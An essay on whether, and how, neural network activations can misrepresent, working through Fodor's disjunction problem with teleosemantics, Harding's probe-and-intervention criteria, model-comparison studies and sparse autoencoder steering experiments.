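S is another massively disjunctive property. It is defined by the network's own responses, so it fits all of them, just as "horse or cow in the dark" fitted all 1,000 occurrences of the animal's state. Cappelen and Dever have reason to prefer "stop sign" because the training labels were about stop signs, and drivers learn more from hearing about stop signs than about S.

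A defender of the evidence view could still explain why adversarial images matter. A smoke machine can fool people into thinking there is a fire, and we call the smoke misleading without thinking it made a mistake. A car that drives past a stop sign has failed to do what it was built to do, but so has a car with worn brakes, and brakes have no content. So the reply shows what we would have to give up if we denied that outputs have content, but not that we can't give it up.

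Alternatively, the network may really represent S, or something like it. *Making AI Intelligible* adapts theories of human content to machines, but in their later paper Cappelen and Dever consider whether AI systems might have "alien" contents that humans lack. They imagine a system that searches huge amounts of data to find out why people in some community are dying younger. It identifies a factor that some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure have in common, and no human word fits it. People might then adopt a new word for this factor, such as "gloobish". But Cappelen and Dever think that networks which classify images, diagnose tumours or assess credit need to share our contents to answer the questions we ask them.

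### From outputs to activations

Many researchers who study the internals of neural networks implicitly use a theory of content. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes theories on which a state represents whatever it correlates with under relevant conditions, such as those of training, and notes that this matches a common way of interpreting units and activation vectors (patterns of activation across many units). Restricting the correlation to training would exclude cows in the dark that the network first encounters afterward, but, as with Dretske's learning period, it might not exclude "horse in daylight".

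In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen apply teleosemantics to activations instead. Wentworth says training might have optimised an activation vector to be active exactly when horses are present, just as evolution optimised hearts to pump blood. The vector would then represent horses, even if the optimisation was imperfect and a cow at night sometimes activates it. To find out what a vector represents, researchers would have to study what training selected for, as well as what the finished network does. Wentworth doesn't necessarily think this is the right approach. He offers it to show that people can work on the problem of misrepresentation, which methods based only on correlations don't address.

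Cappelen and Dever could rely on developers' labels for the correct outputs, but this proposal needs a standard for units in the middle of a network, whose correct activations developers don't usually label. If a model learns to name the animals in pictures, we can perhaps work back from the label "horse" to the units that help to produce it. This is much harder with a language model, whose basic training scores it on how well it predicts the next piece of text. Petersen observes that when we say such a model is hallucinating because it writes that the earth is flat, we are judging it by our own knowledge of the world. It may still have made a good prediction by the standard it was trained on.

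### Errors that training did not discourage

A commenter on the dialogue doubts that past selection can make the response to a cow at night an error. Perhaps none of the animal's ancestors saw a cow at night, so selection never acted against responding to one. Selection also didn't favour responding to the particular horse the animal sees today. Both responses are side effects of a tendency that was useful with other animals in the past.

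Defenders of teleosemantics would answer that only the response to the horse repeats what made the tendency useful. This seems a good answer when we know what counted as success. For a network, what counts as success depends on the scoring function, which may reward some false alarms.

Suppose a network gets a penalty of 20 points for missing a stop sign and one point for a false alarm. It sees 100 blurred pictures that look alike to it, and 10 of them contain a stop sign. The total penalty would be 200 points for ignoring all 100 but only 90 for responding to all of them. Training will therefore push the network towards responding to every such picture, including the 90 without a stop sign. This leaves open whether training optimised the response to track stop signs or blurred things that might be stop signs. Millikan could argue, as she does about beavers, that the false alarms were worth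 having only because of the 10 real signs, so the response means "stop sign" and is false in the other 90 cases. But someone who asked only which pattern of activity training had favoured would conclude that the response tracks blurred things that might be stop signs.

Cappelen and Dever also touch on the effect of costs when they contrast a network that detects loan defaults with one that detects costly defaults. Another commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue suggests training small models on tasks where a detector does best by leaning towards false alarms, or towards misses, and then trying to identify the representations inside them. Researchers would at least know in advance what kinds of error the training had encouraged.

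### One score for the whole network

Training scores a network's outputs, and some commenters doubt that this gives each unit its own function. One imagines a network that recognises objects perfectly using components for things like "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", which would work if there were enough of them, combined in the right way. A smaller version of this example needs only three units and three kinds of picture.

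| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | active | active | inactive |
| submarine | active | inactive | active |
| tarantula | inactive | active | active |

The network outputs "horse" whenever units 1 and 2 are both active, and each of the other two pairs likewise has its own output. It classifies all of these pictures correctly. If unit 1 meant "horse", its response to every submarine would count as an error, even though the network's correct output for submarines depends on that response. "Horse or submarine" seems the better label. A theory that excluded all disjunctive contents would therefore give the wrong result here.

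Suppose that a cow in the dark activates units 1 and 2, so that the network outputs "horse". Further training could correct this by changing either unit. If unit 2 stops responding to such cows, the network no longer outputs "horse", so there is no error left for training to correct, and unit 1 responds to them as before. It would be odd to say that unit 1's response is still a mistake, since it no longer causes an error, but just as odd to say that unit 1's content changed when only unit 2 did.

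The usual training method calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score, so it does put pressure on individual units. But that pressure is towards whatever improves the output, given what all the other units are doing at the time. Another commenter makes a related point about a unit that seems to detect cats but also responds to raccoons. Later parts of the network may correct the error, in which case the model as a whole never confuses the two animals. The same commenter warns that the researchers' tools may be at fault. If they use a second, separately trained network to pick out a "cat" feature, the response to raccoons might come from how they trained that network, while the original model's cat detector works perfectly.

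### Later corrections and predictions

The commenter who raised the problem about cows that nobody's ancestors had seen proposes that what a state means depends on later selection rather than past selection. Suppose a person sees a cow at night and tells a friend about seeing a horse. The friend replies that it was a cow, because it had horns, and from then on cows at night no longer trigger the person's "horse" state. On this view, the response was a malfunction because selection was about to act against it. If later selection favoured responding to such cows, the state would mean "horse or cow at night".

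This deals with errors that never came up in the past, but it works poorly for networks. Developers often stop changing a network's weights when they release it, and after that nothing selects for or against any of its responses. Even if they retrain it, whether today's activation is an error would depend on what they decide to do next month.

Another suggestion is that a mistake is whatever leads to bad predictions. Suppose someone is about to shine a torch on the animal in the dark. If they think they are equally likely to see brown fur or black and white patches, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what their state means. If they confidently expect a horse and see a cow, they were wrong. The commenter who suggests this does not want error to depend on what evolution or training selected for, because they want a theory that also covers things that don't affect anyone's survival,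 such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

Predictions have content too, so for human beings this approach moves the problem from one state to another. The approach may be more useful for a network that predicts text, because anyone can compare its prediction with the word that came next. But a single unit doesn't predict anything by itself. To find out how its activation affects the network's predictions, a researcher has to change the activation and see how those predictions change.

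## Can experiments on activations reveal misrepresentation?

If the unit that responds to 950 horses and 50 cows in the dark belongs to a network that names the animal in a picture, its mixed response has at least four possible explanations. The unit may represent horses, so that its response to the cows is an error. It may represent "horse or cow in the dark", while other units determine which of the two it is. It may be polysemantic and do unrelated jobs, depending on which other units are active. Or the mixture may come from the researchers' method. For example, if they are studying a direction across many units, the tool that picked it out may have blended two directions that work separately in the network.

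All four explanations fit the 1,000 pictures, but they differ over what would probably happen if a researcher lowered the activation for one of the dark cows.

| Explanation | Probable effect of lowering the activation |
|---|---|
| error | the answer changes from "horse" to "cow" |
| disjunctive content | the answer was already "cow", and the network becomes less sure of it |
| polysemantic unit | the unit's other job suffers, and this may have nothing to do with horses |
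| artefact of the method | the answer hardly changes, or several unrelated things change at once |

### Comparing one model with another

Some researchers hope to learn what networks represent by comparing networks with one another, without changing any activations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their activations come to share a structure because the models all approximate the same reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their evidence comes from measuring how similar a model's activations are for each pair of inputs and checking whether the same pairs are similar in another model.

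Landau and Keren argue that this kind of evidence can't solve the disjunction problem. If two models both place dark cows among the horses, they agree perfectly about those pictures, whether both are mistaken about the cows or both represent "horse or cow in the dark".

Landau and Keren also think a result in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the worry has practical consequences. The usual similarity scores tend to rise with model size, even when the models have nothing in common. Wider layers raise the chance score for unrelated activations. Greater depth raises the reported score too, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and texts many times and counted only similarity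 above what the shuffled pairs produced.

They applied the correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 pictures with matching text. It reduced the correlation between a standard global similarity score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a more local measure, based on whether two models agree on the ten nearest neighbours of each input, remained about 0.85.

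The proofs are about similarity scores between models and don't mention any "target property", although Landau and Keren describe this as a proof that larger models have more accidental correlations between their activations and "target properties". The result is also in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the global trend may disappear because of how the correction treats the best match over all layers. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its sign when they compared fixed layers instead. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Even if models do converge, they might be converging on the same mistakes.

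### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes tests that do involve changing activations. They are based on three conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept in some form. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

1. the pattern carries information about the property;
2. the network uses this information to perform its task;
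3. it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and not as a complete theory.

To test whether activations carry information about a property, we train a probe to predict the property from the activations for some inputs, then check its predictions on others. If its average error is low enough, the activations carry the information. This test can't separate "horse" from "horse or dark cow", because the activations carry information about both. Suppose we add 1,000 pictures that show neither horses nor dark cows and don't activate the unit. Knowing whether the unit is active then provides about 0.85 bits of information, out of a possible 1.00, about whether a picture shows a horse, and a full bit about whether it shows a horse or a dark cow.

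Probes can also mislead. Activations preserve most of what was in the input, so a powerful enough probe may learn to recognise horses by itself, even if the network never does. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly labelled inputs. If it succeeds, it can memorise, so its success with the real labels is weak evidence about what the network represents.

To test whether a network uses information about a property, a researcher changes an activation so that probes become less certain about that property, while their predictions about other properties stay roughly the same. If the network was using the information, its output should get worse in a way that reflects the loss. For example, a language model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about grammatical number changes these to 50% each, the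 model was probably using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, its output may be worse, but the change has nothing to do with number.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes a related experiment on a network trained on the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) found that a probe could read the state of the board from the network's activations. When researchers changed the activations for a black piece on square e4 to those for a white piece, the network produced moves that suited a white piece. This is much better evidence that the network represents the board than the probe alone, since a probe may pick up correlations that the network doesn't use.

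### Correcting an activation

For misrepresentation, Harding defines what is called a "correct" intervention, in the sense of one that corrects. Let h be the activations for some input, and a(h) the activations after the intervention. Let p be the true distribution over the possible labels, and g(h) the distribution that a probe g predicts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p ‖ q) measures how far a distribution q is from p, and is zero when they are the same. The intervention is a correct one if:

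- D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h)) for every suitable probe g for the property;
- D(g′(h) ‖ g′(a(h))) ≈ 0 for every suitable probe g′ for any other property.

The first condition requires the intervention to move the activation towards the truth about the property, and the second requires it to keep everything else fixed. The activation misrepresents the property if this intervention improves the network's output in a way that fits the change.

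The conditions refer to every suitable probe because nobody knows how the later layers read the activations, and the probes stand in for the ways they might. A suitable probe predicts well and works in a way that the later layers plausibly could. Harding suggests that it should perhaps be linear and no larger than necessary.

Harding illustrates the test with a hypothetical case. The language model BERT judges whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suspects it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Suppose a probe gives "verb" a probability of 0.8 and "noun" 0.2. The true distribution gives "noun" a probability of 1, so the divergence is −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.3 bits. An intervention that raises the probability of "noun" to 0.7 reduces the divergence to about 0.5 bits, so it meets the first condition.

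The researcher must also check that other properties, such as the tense of "danced", have barely changed. If a tense probe's probability for "past" falls only from 0.95 to 0.94, the divergence is about 0.001 bits, which is close enough to zero. If BERT now gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the original activation misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. If that probability stays the same, the explanation fails for that part of the network, and the researcher can try another part.

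No one can train a probe for every other property, so experiments can only approximate the second condition. One method is to adjust the activations in small steps that bring a probe's prediction closer to the true label, with a penalty for disturbing the other probes. A simpler method is to copy in the activations from a similar sentence that has the right property. But this assumes that the network represented the other sentence correctly, which is the kind of thing the test was supposed to find out. Changing an early layer can also give misleading results, because later layers may compensate for the change or it may produce activations unlike any that normally occur.

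### Does the test answer Fodor?

The test excludes the widest disjunctions. If the property is "horse or cow in the dark", the true label is "yes" for all 1,000 pictures that activate the unit, so there are no errors to correct among them. The unit can still be wrong about pictures that leave it inactive. If it fails to activate for a horse behind a fence, it is wrong about that horse even if it represents "horse or cow in the dark". Only a property such as "whatever activates this unit" makes error impossible, and that property fails the third criterion.

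Narrower disjunctions are harder to exclude. Suppose that 30 of the 50 cows are brown and the other 20 are black and white. If the content is "horse or brown cow in the dark", the responses to the 20 black and white cows are errors. Lowering the activation for those 20 would help a network that has to find horses, so this disjunction seems to pass the test, as "horse" does. Harding's criteria don't include a rule that favours the content whose corrections help most. Such a rule would favour "horse", since correcting for "horse" fixes 50 pictures and correcting for the disjunction fixes only 20.

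Holding other properties fixed does not help either. For the 20 black and white cows, "horse" and "horse or brown cow in the dark" are both false, and any change that corrects one will almost certainly correct the other. Harding accepts that when two properties are too closely correlated to separate, it may be indeterminate which of them the network represents, and says that the criteria do little to fix determinate content.

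The result also depends on the task. For a network that has to find horses, lowering the activation for the 50 dark cows raises the number of correct answers from 950 to 1,000. For a network that has to find large animals, the same change lowers the number from 1,000 to 950. The unit and its activations could be identical in both networks, yet its response to the cows would be an error only in the network that has to find horses.

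Harding deliberately makes representation relative to a task that the researcher specifies. That may be all an engineer needs, since someone who wants to fix a horse detector already knows what it is for. But Harding's test would not have satisfied Fodor, because the researcher chooses both the property and the task. We could instead use the network's history to determine the task, as Shea's account of functions would suggest. But Harding points out that developers often train a model on one objective and tune it on another, and that people then use it for tasks it was never trained to do.

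### Is the possibility of error part of what fixes content?

The philosopher David Chalmers raises a different objection in a footnote to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks information and use can help determine what a state represents, but the possibility of misrepresentation is a condition a theory of content has to meet. If a theory implies that a state can never be wrong, that is a reason to reject the theory, but it doesn't tell us what the state represents.

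The objection seems right about the third criterion as Harding first states it. "Horse", "horse or brown cow in the dark" and "horse in daylight" all allow for error, so the possibility of error gives no reason to prefer one of them. The intervention goes further by showing that a particular activation can be the cause of a particular failure. But the experimenter still has to specify which property to correct, and needs some basis other than the possibility of error for choosing it.

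Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reach a similar difficulty in a different way. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects, suitably translated, as interventions on the algorithm's variables. In one of their examples, a network is given two pairs of items, say a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. A simple algorithm for this computes one variable for whether the shapes match and another for whether the faces match, then compares them.

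Researchers had earlier found this algorithm in a trained network, but only after rotating the space of activations. The variables corresponded to directions in that space, and the researchers could not match them to groups of individual units. Looking for the content of a single unit may therefore be a mistake.

A network might follow the algorithm with one exception. A certain smile and a certain frown put it into the state that matching faces usually produce, and it gives the wrong answer. Strictly speaking, this network implements only a second algorithm, which fits it perfectly because it counts this smile and this frown as a match but is otherwise the same. Under the second algorithm, the state means something like "matching, or this smile and this frown", and is not in error. This is the disjunction problem again, since it is also natural to say that the network misrepresents the two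 faces as matching.

Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some algorithms to others that fit the network more accurately. They suggest that one could prefer the simpler algorithm because it may be more useful for making predictions, or because some larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it.

The appeal to prediction works better for isolated mistakes than for systematic ones. If the smile and the frown are a quirk, the simple algorithm will do well on new faces. But if nearly every cow in the dark activates the horse unit, an algorithm with a variable for "horse or cow in the dark" will predict the unit's next response better than one with a variable for "horse". These responses would still be errors under the appeal to correction, but only if something in the larger system corrects them.

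### Bad predictions

Researchers could also judge an activation by the predictions it leads the network to make, as one commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposed with the example of the torch. The commenter also mentions predictions about how an animal will look from another angle or react to a carrot. In an experiment, a researcher could show a network a cow in the dark, raise or lower the unit's activation, and record what the network predicts the animal will look like in the light. The activation would be in error if it made the network predict a horse with high confidence.

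The commenter's rule has an advantage over Harding's test, because the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance that the network should detect horses. But the rule seems to need a further decision about how confident a prediction has to be before it counts as wrong. Since 95% of the animals that activate the unit are horses, a network with no other information should give "horse" a probability of 0.95. It will make a large prediction error for the one animal in 20 that is a cow, even though it couldn't have done better with the information it had. We could say that the unit misrepresented each of those cows, or that it correctly indicated a 95% chance of a horse.

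### Features for known names

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to run related experiments on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to re-express a model's activations in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once. One that Anthropic applied to its model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with about 100 active at a time.

One of these features responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, but *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* notes that other bridges can activate it too. The inputs alone might therefore suggest that its content is "Golden Gate Bridge or certain other bridges". But when researchers amplified the feature, Claude began to talk obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge. This favours the narrower content, and perhaps the responses to other bridges are errors. To apply Harding's test,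 a researcher would have to reduce the feature's activation when the text is about another bridge and see whether Claude's answers improve.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2025) provides a clearer link between a feature and false answers. It describes directions, also found with sparse autoencoders, that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing, such as an athlete or a film. The researchers found that steering the model along these directions could make it refuse to answer questions about things it knew, or invent details about unknown things when it would otherwise have refused.

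According to Sify's *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie*, Anthropic's researchers compared Claude's responses about the basketball player Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", a person they had made up. When they activated the features for known names and suppressed the ones that lead Claude to decline, Claude confidently gave a false answer about Batkin.

These experiments are good evidence that the models use the features. They also show how a "known name" feature could be wrong, because activating it for an unknown name has the same sort of effect as a known name. But the researchers produced the false activation themselves, much as an electrode might produce a thought of a horse. Undoing it would improve the answer only by reversing their own interference.

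A stricter test would start with an invented name that activates the feature without intervention and leads the model to produce a made-up answer. If lowering the feature then caused the model to respond "I don't know" without changing how it handled other properties, the activation would meet Harding's condition for misrepresentation. This assumes that the model's task is to answer truthfully and not just to predict text.
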